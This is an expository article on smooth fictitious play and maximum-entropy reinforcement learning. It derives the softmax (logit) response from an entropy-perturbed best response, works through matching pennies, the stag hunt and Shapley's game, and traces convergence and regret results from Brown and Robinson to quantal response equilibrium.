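# Smooth fictitious play and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning: entropy as a perturbation of the best response

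## Best responses, entropy and the softmax formula

Smooth fictitious play is a learning rule from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Two or more players play the same game repeatedly. Each keeps a running average of what the others have done, works out which action would give the highest payoff against that average, and plays that action most often but not always. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for keeping the agent's behaviour random, and entropy is the standard measure of that randomness. Although the two methods grew out of different problems, both turn payoffs into probabilities with the same formula, which most programmers know as softmax.

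### Games and best responses

A normal-form game has a finite set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. All players move once, at the same time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a dictionary of correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning, uses the same few two-action games throughout, and two of them cover most of what a newcomer needs.

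In matching pennies two players each show one face of a coin. The row player wins if the faces match and the column player wins if they differ (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game: whatever one player gains the other loses. The stag hunt is a coordination game instead. Two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone does badly, and hare is a safe 3 whatever the other does:

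| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one of them. Players randomise independently, so a player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs in the table, with each cell weighted by the product of the probabilities of its actions. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given the other players' strategies. Some pure strategy is always a best response, because a mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of its actions' expected payoffs and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

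A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell one player would rather switch. In its only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. The stag hunt has three equilibria: both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or both hunt stag with probability 2/3. In the third, stag and hare each have an expected payoff of 3.

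The stag hunt is also a potential game, meaning that there is a single function Φ of the joint action such that, whenever one player changes action, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Here Φ can be 1 when both hunt stag, 2 when both hunt hare and 0 in the mismatched cells. A hunter who leaves the joint stag hunt for hare loses 1, and Φ falls from 1 to 0; a hunter who leaves the joint hare hunt for stag loses 2, and Φ falls from 2 to 0. Φ is highest at the equilibrium that pays less because it tracks incentives to switch, not welfare. In a potential game, a run of improving moves must end, since each one raises Φ. In matching pennies, improving moves cycle through all four cells, so no such function exists. This makes the two games opposite test cases for any learning rule.

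### Decisions that unfold over time

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, which is a mixed strategy for that state.

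The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Under the best policy the Q-values obey the Bellman equation, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, writes as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. The value of acting now is the reward now plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from the next state on.

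Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a three-cell corridor. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best value V from the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.9 · V, so V = 0.8/0.82 ≈ 0.976. The same reasoning gives 0.857 for the first cell.

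When the other players in a game hold their strategies fixed, the remaining player faces a list of numbers, u₁ to uₙ, which are the expected payoffs of the n available actions. An agent in a given state of a Markov decision process faces the same kind of list, made up of its Q-values in that state. An action with the largest value is called a pure best response in game theory and a greedy action in reinforcement learning.

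### Adding entropy to the maximum

A small change in the opponent's strategy can completely change the best response. Suppose the column player in matching pennies shows heads with probability q. The row player expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so the best response is tails with certainty at q = 0.49 and heads with certainty at q = 0.51. At exactly one half, every strategy is a best response. A learner whose estimate of q fluctuates around one half will therefore switch between always playing heads and always playing tails. It will also stop trying any action that currently looks second best, which is a problem when the payoffs are uncertain. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, give both reasons for smoothing the choice: it makes the best response unique for players who already know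 the game, and it ensures that players who see only their own payoffs keep trying every action.

The usual way to smooth the choice is to add Shannon entropy to the payoff. For a distribution p over n actions,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

with natural logarithms and with 0 log 0 counted as 0. Entropy is 0 when one action has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. Let τ > 0 be the weight on entropy, which both fields call the temperature. The player now chooses p to maximise

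Σ pᵢuᵢ + τH(p).

The answer has a closed form. The highest attainable value is

τ log Σ exp(uᵢ/τ),

and exactly one distribution attains it, the logit response σᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ).

A textbook would prove this with a Lagrange multiplier, but there is a shorter argument, which *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses on the reinforcement learning side. Write Z for the sum Σ exp(uⱼ/τ). Taking logarithms in the definition of σ gives uᵢ = τ log σᵢ + τ log Z. Substitute this for uᵢ in the objective. Since the probabilities pᵢ add up to 1, the term τ log Z comes out of the sum, and what remains is

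Σ pᵢuᵢ + τH(p) = τ log Z − τ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/σᵢ).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from σ to p, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and σ are equal. So the objective is at most τ log Z, and it reaches that value only at the logit response σ. For any other p, the objective falls short of this maximum by τ times the divergence.

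The logit response approaches the best response as τ goes to 0, provided there is only one, and the uniform distribution as τ goes to infinity. For any positive, finite τ, every action has positive probability. This is because the slope of the entropy function becomes infinite at the edge of the set of distributions, so moving a small enough probability onto an unused action always raises the entropy term by more than it lowers the expected payoff. The resulting probability can still be very small. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) gives an upper bound of exp(−g/τ) for an action whose payoff is g below the best.

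*Consistency of vanishing smooth fictitious play* (2011) treats entropy as one of a family of perturbation functions that all yield a smooth best response. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) lists the log-barrier, which replaces H(p) with Σ log pᵢ, as another standard choice. Entropy is the popular choice, partly because its solution is a short formula.

Names and notation for the softmax formula vary between papers. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, list the names for σ: softmax, Boltzmann distribution, Gibbs map, logit choice rule and perturbed best response. They also warn that some authors use "softmax" for the number τ log Σ exp(uᵢ/τ), which others call log-sum-exp or the soft value, and that physicists call the expression under the maximum free energy. Gao and Pavel, like Garrido-Merchán, use the inverse temperature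 λ = 1/τ, so a large λ means sharp choices. Murphy multiplies the entropy term by α, and *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* writes the temperature as β. Anyone comparing two theorems must first check whether the parameter multiplies the entropy or the payoff.

### The formula at work

Take three actions with payoffs 1, 0.5 and 0, an example from Garrido-Merchán. At τ = 1 the three exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1. They add up to 5.367, and the logarithm of that is the soft value, 1.680. The best action gets 2.718/5.367, a probability of 0.506. At τ = 0.1 the soft value is 1.0007 and the best action has probability 0.993. It helps to split the soft value into the payoff the player actually expects and the entropy bonus on top:

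| τ | Probability of best action | Expected payoff | Entropy bonus τH | Soft value | Payoff given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.367 | 0.53 | 5.48 | 6.01 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.660 | 1.020 | 1.680 | 0.340 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.9966 | 0.0041 | 1.0007 | 0.0034 |

The soft value always exceeds the true maximum of 1, and at high temperatures it consists almost entirely of the entropy bonus. Garrido-Merchán warns that lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 during training will therefore reduce the reported value by about 0.68, even though the expected payoff rises from 0.660 to 0.997.

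In matching pennies, suppose the column player shows heads with probability 0.7. The row player's expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from heads and −0.4 from tails. With only two actions, the logit response at temperature τ depends only on the difference between their expected payoffs, here 0.8, and the probability of heads is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8/τ)). This is 0.690 at τ = 1 and 0.982 at τ = 0.2, whereas the ordinary best response is to play heads every time. If the column player mixes evenly, both expected payoffs are 0 and the logit probability of heads is one half at every temperature.

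The softmax response also removes the jump at one half. At τ = 0.2, when the column player moves from q = 0.49 to q = 0.51, the row player's probability of heads rises from 0.45 to 0.55, rather than from 0 to 1 as it would under the exact best response.

### What the softening costs

A logit response sometimes plays inferior actions, so it earns less than a best response. The loss has a simple ceiling: with n actions it is at most τ log n. The proof takes two steps. A pure best response was one of the candidates in the maximisation, and it would have scored max u with no entropy bonus, so the logit response must score at least that much:

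Σ σᵢuᵢ + τH(σ) ≥ max u.

The payoff given up, max u − Σ σᵢuᵢ, is therefore at most τH(σ), and entropy never exceeds log n.

Gao and Pavel show that the soft value is at least max u and exceeds it by at most the same quantity, τ log n. This holds because the sum of n exponentials is at least its largest term and at most n times that term.

For the three-action example the ceiling is 1.099τ, and the losses in the table are well under it. The ceiling is loose in general. The loss is largest when all the inferior actions fall short of the best by the same particular amount, which gives a maximum of about 0.463τ with three actions and 0.278τ with two. These limits shrink in proportion to τ, but the loss itself can shrink faster. In the table it falls about a hundredfold as τ drops from 1 to 0.1. At any fixed temperature the loss stays above zero unless all the payoffs are equal, so algorithms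 that aim at the true optimum have to lower τ during training. One scheme in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) halves τ from one stage of training to the next.

The bound also applies when both players in a two-player zero-sum game use logit responses to each other, which is called a quantal response equilibrium. Each player could then gain at most τ log A by switching to a best response, where A is the larger of the two action counts. Faizal and colleagues state that setting τ to ε/(2 log A) or less keeps the two players' total possible gain below ε. For matching pennies with ε = 0.01, this gives a maximum temperature of about 0.007.

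In *Optimal Approximation* (2020), Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues show that whether another rule can improve on the logit response's tradeoff between smoothness and loss depends on how smoothness is measured. If it is measured by changes in the ratios between probabilities, no rule with the same guaranteed loss can be smoother than the logit response by more than a constant factor. If it is measured by changes in the probabilities themselves, a piecewise linear rule that they construct can be smoother by a factor of order log n, and it never plays an action more than a set amount below the best. The formula's use in both fields therefore does not show that it is the one right way to soften a maximum. The formula is older than either method. Epasto and colleagues trace it to a 1959 model of individual choice by the psychologist Duncan Luce and, before that, to Boltzmann's statistical physics.

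### One formula, two fields

According to Garrido-Merchán, game theorists use the softmax to model human error, while reinforcement learning researchers use it to make an optimisation problem well behaved. This difference in motive doesn't change the equations, but differences in where the numbers uᵢ come from could matter.

In a game, the values in the softmax depend on what the other players do, so each player's logit response changes as the others adjust. An equilibrium is a fixed point at which every player's softmax is consistent with everyone else's. A Markov decision process may have no other players, but its Q-values include future rewards. If the agent collects an entropy bonus at every step, its current Q-values also include the bonuses it expects later. A single decision by a single player has neither complication, so in that case the two fields solve the same problem.

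Garrido-Merchán sorts claims of this kind into three groups by strength. In the first, two models are the same object under two names. In the second, they are different objects connected by a theorem that carries values and solutions across intact. In the third, they merely look alike, and a result about one guarantees nothing about the other. The formula shared by smooth fictitious play and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning belongs in the first group. The question is whether the same is true of the learning rules, the points where they settle, the conditions under which they settle, and the effect of the added randomness on players who are all exploring at once.

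## From fictitious play to smooth fictitious play, 1951–1995

### Brown's rule

Fictitious play began as a way to calculate equilibria. *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949), a RAND Corporation memorandum, listed several dynamical systems whose steady states solve a game. In 1951, Brown published a paper presenting the procedure now called fictitious play. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as if they were the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays a best response. The first move is arbitrary.

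In a two-player zero-sum game, let A be the matrix of the row player's payoffs, and let x̄ and ȳ be the frequencies with which the row and column players have used their actions in the first t rounds. In round t + 1 the row player picks a row i with the largest entry of Aȳ, and the column player picks a column j with the smallest entry of x̄ᵀA. The new frequencies are

x̄ + (eᵢ − x̄)/(t + 1) and ȳ + (eⱼ − ȳ)/(t + 1),

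where eᵢ is the strategy that always plays i. Each new observation therefore counts for less than the one before. Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs. (Strictly speaking, this is the textbook version. Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's own process updated the players' beliefs in a different order.)

Matching pennies is small enough to run by hand. Suppose both players open with heads and choose heads whenever their two actions tie. After round 1 the row player, who wants to match, has seen only heads and plays heads again. The column player, who wants to differ, switches to tails. After round 2 the column player's record is one head and one tail, so the row player faces a tie and stays with heads. By round 4 tails has the lead and the row player switches. Play goes on like this:

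| Rounds | Row plays | Column plays | Row's share of heads so far | Column's share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2–3 | heads | tails | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4–6 | tails | tails | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 7–10 | tails | heads | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 11–15 | heads | heads | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 16–21 | heads | tails | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Play always cycles through the four cells in the order of the improving moves, and the k-th stay in a cell lasts exactly k rounds. Each successive stay is a smaller fraction of the history so far, so both players' shares of heads approach one half, the equilibrium.

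The exploitability of the two players' average strategies measures how close they are to equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response against the other's average, and papers on zero-sum games usually call it the duality gap. In matching pennies it is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|, where p and q are the two players' shares of heads. It is 0.40 after 10 rounds, 0.22 after 55 and 0.15 after 105, and in the long run it falls like √(2/t).

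Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the exploitability of the averages in Brown's procedure goes to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The proof is an induction that removes one row or column of the matrix at a time. Later authors found that fictitious play also converges in other classes of games, including potential games such as the stag hunt and, except in degenerate cases with ties, games in which one player has only two actions.

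Robinson's theorem guarantees that the averages approach the set of equilibria, which may contain more than one point. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studied games in which one player has a whole region of equilibrium strategies, all of them using every action. For example, suppose the row player's payoffs are 1, 0 and ¼ in the first row and 0, 1 and ¼ in the second. In equilibrium, the column player always chooses the third column, and the row player can choose the first row with any probability from ¼ to ¾. Moon proved that if the row player's average starts outside the equilibrium region in such a game, it never converges to a single equilibrium, however the players break ties.

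### What can go wrong

The averages in the table converge even though the players' behaviour does not, and neither player ever mixes evenly. The row player plays heads for 3 rounds, tails for 7, heads for 11 and tails for 15, so anyone watching could predict almost every move. These runs occur because the best response jumps when the opponent's average crosses one half. An observer who checked only the averages would wrongly conclude that the players had learned to randomise.

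Outside zero-sum games even the averages can fail to settle. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game with three actions per player, which *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, describes as a variation on rock-paper-scissors. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, write its payoffs like this, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
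|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Centre** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium of Shapley's game, each player uses all three actions equally often. If play starts at Up and Middle, where the column player earns 1, the row player prefers to switch to Down. The column player then prefers Left, the row player responds with Centre, and after six switches they are back where they started without visiting the diagonal. Matching pennies has a similar cycle, but there each stay in a cell is only one round longer than the last, so its effect on the averages fades. In Shapley's game the stays grow in proportion to the number of rounds already played. Each new stay therefore shifts the averages as far as the last one did, and they circle the equilibrium forever without converging to it.

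The remaining defect concerns a player whose opponent doesn't follow the rule. *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play* (Faure and Benaïm, 2011) gives an example in matching pennies, where a match pays 1 and a mismatch 0. The player who wants a match starts with a slight belief in tails, as if one earlier observation had been one third heads and two thirds tails. The opponent simply alternates, starting with heads. The player first chooses tails and loses. Heads now leads in the player's record, so the player chooses heads just as the opponent switches to tails. This pattern repeats and the player loses every round, while always playing heads would have won half of them. Average regret, the amount by which the best fixed action beats the actual play, therefore stays at ½.

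Every deterministic rule has this problem. Fudenberg and Levine explain that an opponent who can predict a player's next action can always choose the most damaging reply, so any rule with a guarantee against every opponent must randomise at least some of the time.

### How slow is it?

Robinson's induction also shows that in a game with m rows and n columns, the exploitability after t rounds falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m + n − 2)). For a ten-by-ten game the exponent is −1/18, so reducing the exploitability to 0.01 might take on the order of 10³⁶ rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, which would reduce this to about 10⁴ rounds, ignoring constants. The matching pennies run above has exactly the conjectured rate.

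There was some reason to expect this, because exploitability falls as fast as 1/t in a continuous-time version of fictitious play, where the averages drift steadily towards the best responses. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) prove in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* that one round of fictitious play multiplies the exploitability by t/(t + 1) as long as neither player's best response changes. This lemma explains the faster rate, since it means the product of exploitability and t stays constant between switches. In the matching pennies run, the product is 4 from round 3 to 14, 6 from round 15 to 20 and 8 from round 21 to 44. It rises only when a player overshoots a tie by a whole round, so the speed of fictitious play depends on the total of these overshoots. Markakis and Santorinaios recover the 1/t rate, with a constant that depends on the game, by choosing each step size to reduce the exploitability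 as much as possible.

The first counterexample to Karlin's conjecture, given by Daskalakis and Pan (2014) in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, depends on how ties are broken. In the game they used, both players name a number from 1 to n, and the row player wins 1 if the numbers agree. Brown's rule lets a player choose any of several tied best responses, and Daskalakis and Pan chose among them at each step to slow the process. They set one number aside while the players follow a slow path of the game with n − 1 numbers, then level the counts and repeat. The exploitability then falls only like t^(−1/n).

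They called Karlin's original claim, which allows any tie-breaking, the strong conjecture, and left open a weak conjecture in which players break ties by a fixed order or at random. Their preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking suggested that the weak conjecture might be true. In 2021 Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved the t^(−1/2) rate for the game in their counterexample when each player has a fixed order of preference among tied actions. The counterexample could therefore still look like an artefact of adversarial tie-breaking.

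In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) showed that fictitious play can converge more slowly than Karlin's rate of t^(−1/2) even without ties after the first step. Wang built a ten-by-ten zero-sum game in which exploitability falls no faster than t^(−1/3). The game is based on rock-paper-scissors, where two fictitious players make the same moves as each other, in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on. The highest cumulative payoff of any action then grows like √t, and dividing by t gives Karlin's rate. Wang linked three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play stays within one copy for a long phase, moves to the next and eventually comes back. In the meantime, the payoffs that link the copies undo the progress made in each one, so the players start again almost from scratch when they return. The k-th phase lasts roughly k² rounds and raises the highest cumulative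 payoff by roughly k. After k phases, about k³ rounds have passed and the highest cumulative payoff is about k², so exploitability is proportional to 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, apply this kind of construction recursively. They start from rock-paper-scissors, and at each step they keep the previous game intact and add a few actions that make play repeatedly revisit long stretches of the old trajectory. For every integer k ≥ 2, this gives a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which exploitability falls like t^(−1/k). Every best response after the prescribed opening move is unique.

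| k | Actions per player | Rate | Extra rounds needed to halve the exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |

So no single power of t bounds the speed of fictitious play in all zero-sum games, and this result does not depend on tie-breaking. The three researchers developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and its proof has a machine-checked version in the proof language Lean. It is not known whether fictitious play can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows in games without ties, or which properties of a game make Karlin's rate hold.

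### Random shocks to the payoffs

An idea about mixed strategies led to a fix for the jumping best response. In 1973 John Harsanyi proposed that players who seem to randomise may be reacting to small private influences on their payoffs, such as a passing preference for heads. Each player has a clear best action in every round, but an outsider who can't see these influences can predict only the probability of each action.

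Suppose that in each round of matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, a random shock uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1 is added to the row player's advantage from playing heads over tails. If the column player shows heads with probability q, that advantage is 4q − 2 before the shock. Without the shock, the row player's probability of heads would jump from 0 to 1 at q = 0.5. With it, the probability is 0 for q up to 0.475 and then rises linearly to 1 at q = 0.525. At q = 0.51, for example, it is 0.7.

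Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps put fictitious play into this setting in 1993. In their stochastic fictitious play, each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies after adding a fresh shock to each payoff. The probability of each action is then a continuous function of the player's beliefs, so if the beliefs settle, the behaviour settles too. When the average in the example approaches one half, the players actually choose heads about half the time.

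The shape of the slope depends on the distribution of the shocks. If the shocks to the actions are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution with scale τ, a standard distribution in extreme value statistics, the player chooses action i with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ). This is the familiar logit response, derived here without using entropy.

### The exponential rule and its guarantee

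Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, considered a player who faces an unpredictable opponent. They showed that if the player chooses each action with a probability exponential in its payoff against the opponent's past frequencies of play, the player earns nearly as much as the best fixed action would have, whatever the opponent does. They also found that ordinary fictitious play does well if it switches between actions infrequently. This fits the examples above, where two fictitious players in matching pennies switch less and less often, while the alternating opponent forces a switch in every round.

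*Conditional Universal Consistency* derives the exponential rule by maximising expected payoff plus entropy, and proves a more general guarantee. The argument is short for a single record of past play. The player has n actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and observes the opponent's action after every round, so can calculate what each action would have earned. Let uₜ be the list of those n payoffs in round t, and ūₜ their average over the first t rounds. In round t + 1 the player uses the logit response to ūₜ, written σ.

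The proof follows one number, t·V(ūₜ), where V(ū) = τ log Σ exp(ūᵢ/τ) is the soft value. When round t + 1 arrives, the average moves by (uₜ₊₁ − ūₜ)/(t + 1). The slope of V at ūₜ is exactly σ, and V bends so gently that a straight-line estimate is off by at most 1/(2τ(t + 1)²). Multiplying by t + 1 gives

(t + 1)·V(ūₜ₊₁) ≤ (t + 1)·V(ūₜ) + σ·(uₜ₊₁ − ūₜ) + 1/(2τ(t + 1)).

The soft value splits into expected payoff and entropy bonus, V(ūₜ) = σ·ūₜ + τH(σ). Substituting this into one of the t + 1 copies of V(ūₜ) on the right makes the terms in σ·ūₜ cancel:

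(t + 1)·V(ūₜ₊₁) − t·V(ūₜ) ≤ σ·uₜ₊₁ + τH(σ) + 1/(2τ(t + 1)).

In words, the tracked number grows in each round by no more than the payoff the player expects to earn in that round, plus an entropy term, plus an error that dies away. Now add up T rounds and divide by T. The left side becomes V(ū_T), which is at least as large as the average payoff of the best fixed action. Entropy is at most log n. The result is

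average regret ≤ τ log n + (1 + log T)/(2τT).

With two actions, τ = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.069 + 0.040, and the second part shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The bound holds however the opponent chooses, provided the opponent moves without seeing the outcome of the player's current random draw. By the law of large numbers, the average difference between expected and actual payoffs goes to zero. Fudenberg and Levine's published constant is twice as large because they allow perturbation functions that can be negative. Entropy is never negative, so one of their two terms drops out.

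Against the opponent who alternates between heads and tails, a player using the smooth rule eventually wins half the rounds. The averages for heads and tails differ by less and less, so at a fixed temperature the player ends up choosing each about half the time.

Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that winning half the rounds against such an obvious pattern is a weak result. Low regret means only that no single fixed action would have done better. To improve on this, they let the player sort the rounds into categories and run a separate smooth fictitious play in each. A player who keeps one record for the rounds after heads and another for the rounds after tails soon wins nearly every time. Regret also treats the opponent's moves as fixed, ignoring how they would have changed if the player had acted differently, and no sorting removes this limitation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against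 an opponent who copies the player's last move, always defecting leaves the player with no regret, because defection is the better reply to anything the opponent does in a given round, but always cooperating would have earned much more.

### Follow the regularised leader

Computer scientists knew nearly the same rule from the study of online prediction, where a forecaster chooses repeatedly among n options and learns afterwards how each of them would have done. The simplest method there is to follow the leader, that is, to pick the option with the best total so far. In a game this is fictitious play. Follow-the-regularised-leader chooses a distribution p instead, so as to maximise

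Σ pᵢSᵢ + H(p)/η,

where Sᵢ is the total payoff of option i so far and η is called the learning rate. Abernethy and colleagues describe methods of this family as smoothed or regularised variants of fictitious play.

With the entropy term the match with smooth fictitious play is exact, and the proof takes one line. Smooth fictitious play maximises Σ pᵢūᵢ + τH(p) over averages. Multiplying by t changes nothing about which p is best, and since Sᵢ = tūᵢ the objective becomes Σ pᵢSᵢ + τt·H(p). The two rules choose the same probabilities in every round if

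η = 1/(τt).

What the fields take to be the default is different, though. A game theorist who holds the temperature fixed has a learning rate that falls like 1/t. A computer scientist who holds the learning rate fixed has a temperature that falls like 1/t. Both would describe their method as the version with a constant parameter, and their guarantees aren't the same:

| Temperature on average payoffs | Learning rate on summed payoffs | Bound on average regret after t rounds |
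|---|---|---|
| fixed at τ | 1/(τt) | τ log n, plus a term that vanishes |
| c/√t | 1/(c√t) | a constant times √(log n/t), for a suitable c |
| 1/(ηt) | fixed at η | log n/(ηt) + η/8 |
| 0 (fictitious play) | infinite | none that vanishes |

### Letting the temperature fall

At a fixed temperature the guarantee never gets better than τ log n, so it is natural to lower τ as play goes on. If τ falls too quickly, the rule turns into fictitious play before the averages are reliable and has the same weakness. Faure and Benaïm found that regret vanishes against every opponent if 1/τ grows no faster than t^a for some a < 1, but need not vanish if 1/τ = t.

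Their example is again the alternating opponent. At that speed, the gap between the heads and tails averages shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature falls, and the player never comes close to mixing evenly. The player eventually matches with probability 0.417 in odd rounds and 0.339 in even ones, so the average regret tends to about 0.122. In the computer scientist's terms, this is a fixed learning rate of 1, for which the table's upper bound on long-run regret is 1/8, or 0.125. Simple alternation therefore causes regret within 3 per cent of the most that any opponent could cause.

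Faure and Benaïm's theorem gives no rate, but we can get one from the proof above. Lowering τ lowers the soft value, so a falling temperature cannot raise the running total, and the regret after T rounds is at most the average of τₜ log n + 1/(2τₜt) over those rounds. Lowering the temperature reduces the first term but increases the second. With τₜ = c/√t, both terms shrink as 1/√t, and for c = 1/√(2 log n) the average regret is at most 2√(2 log n/T).

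In a two-player zero-sum game, a bound on regret also bounds the exploitability of the players' average strategies. Suppose each player has average regret of at most r. The row player's best reply to the column player's average strategy then earns at most r more per round than the row player actually earned, and the same holds for the column player. Adding these two gains shows that the exploitability of the average strategies is at most 2r. If both players use the exponential rule with a temperature of c/√t, exploitability therefore falls like t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, including those in which Abernethy and colleagues made fictitious play arbitrarily slow, so Karlin's rate is correct for the smoothed rule. The bound depends on the number of actions, n, only through √(log n).

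Dziwoki and Horčík (2026), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, put the same mathematics to practical use. Many programs for large games never handle the full payoff matrix and instead call a best-response oracle, a subroutine that returns a best reply to a given mixed strategy. Hazan and Koren had proved that any algorithm restricted to such calls needs a number of rounds that grows at least about as fast as √n. Dziwoki and Horčík let the oracle add Gumbel noise to the payoffs before it chooses a reply. With this noise, stochastic fictitious play finds a pair of strategies with exploitability ε within an expected number of rounds proportional to log n/ε².

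In the proof, the process runs for ((2 + √(2 log n))/ε)² rounds, succeeds by then with probability at least one half, and restarts if it fails. For ε = 0.1, that means about 3,300 rounds with a thousand actions and about 5,300 with a million. The noise added to the summed payoffs has a fixed scale, chosen in advance to suit the number of rounds, so the temperature relative to average payoffs falls like 1/t. The fixed learning rate is harmless here because the process stops before the η/8 term can matter.

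Dziwoki and Horčík also tried the noise on double oracle, a method that solves a small game exactly, adds each player's best reply to the list of available actions, and repeats. In a game where both players name a number and the smaller one wins, double oracle can move down from n one number at a time. With random perturbations, it jumps about halfway down on average and needs around 4 log n rounds. In games with random payoffs, the perturbations brought no speed-up. In a plain payoff matrix, the noisy oracle also has to draw a shock for every action, which is the work that oracles were meant to avoid. In games with more structure, they perturb the rewards of individual moves instead. This takes little computation but no longer gives exactly the logit response, and the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

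### Where smooth play comes to rest

With a fixed temperature, smooth fictitious play can settle only where each player's frequencies equal the logit response to the other's, which is a different condition from Nash equilibrium. On average, round t + 1 changes the row player's frequencies x̄ by (σ(ȳ) − x̄)/(t + 1), where σ(ȳ) is the row player's logit response to the column player's frequencies ȳ. The column player's frequencies change in the same way.

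Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this condition in 1995 as quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a model of how people play games in the laboratory, where they make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff. Their definition allows other perturbed best responses, but the logit form is the usual one. At least one QRE exists at every positive temperature, because a continuous map from the set of strategy profiles to itself must have a fixed point.

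In ordinary matching pennies the QRE is an even mix at every temperature, the same as the Nash equilibrium. To separate the two, raise the row player's payoff for matching on heads from 1 to 3 and leave everything else alone. In the Nash equilibrium the row player still shows heads half the time, since that is what keeps the column player indifferent, and only the column player changes, to heads one third of the time. The logit QRE has the row player respond to the larger prize:

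| | Row's probability of heads | Column's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| QRE, τ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| QRE, τ = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Play may not converge to a rest point even when one exists. In Shapley's game, the even mix over three actions is a QRE at every temperature because it gives all three actions the same expected payoff. Fudenberg and Levine simulated the exponential rule at a temperature of 0.025 in a version of the game with a payoff of ¼ for both players in each diagonal cell. They started play close to the even mix and ran it for about 16,000 rounds. Play still went into the cycle, and the diagonal cells, which would make up a third of outcomes under the even mix, almost disappeared.

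## When random noise and an entropy term are the same thing, 1999–2007

The logit response has two derivations. A player who adds Gumbel shocks to the payoffs and picks the best action follows it, and so does a player who adds τ times the entropy and picks the best distribution. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, generalized this equivalence by proving that for every smooth random shock, some entropy-like term produces exactly the same choice probabilities. They wanted the result to study learning. Fudenberg and Kreps had put random shocks into fictitious play in 1993, but in 2002 the convergence proofs still covered only games with two actions per player. With more actions, the choice probabilities are multiple integrals over the shocks and are hard to work with directly.

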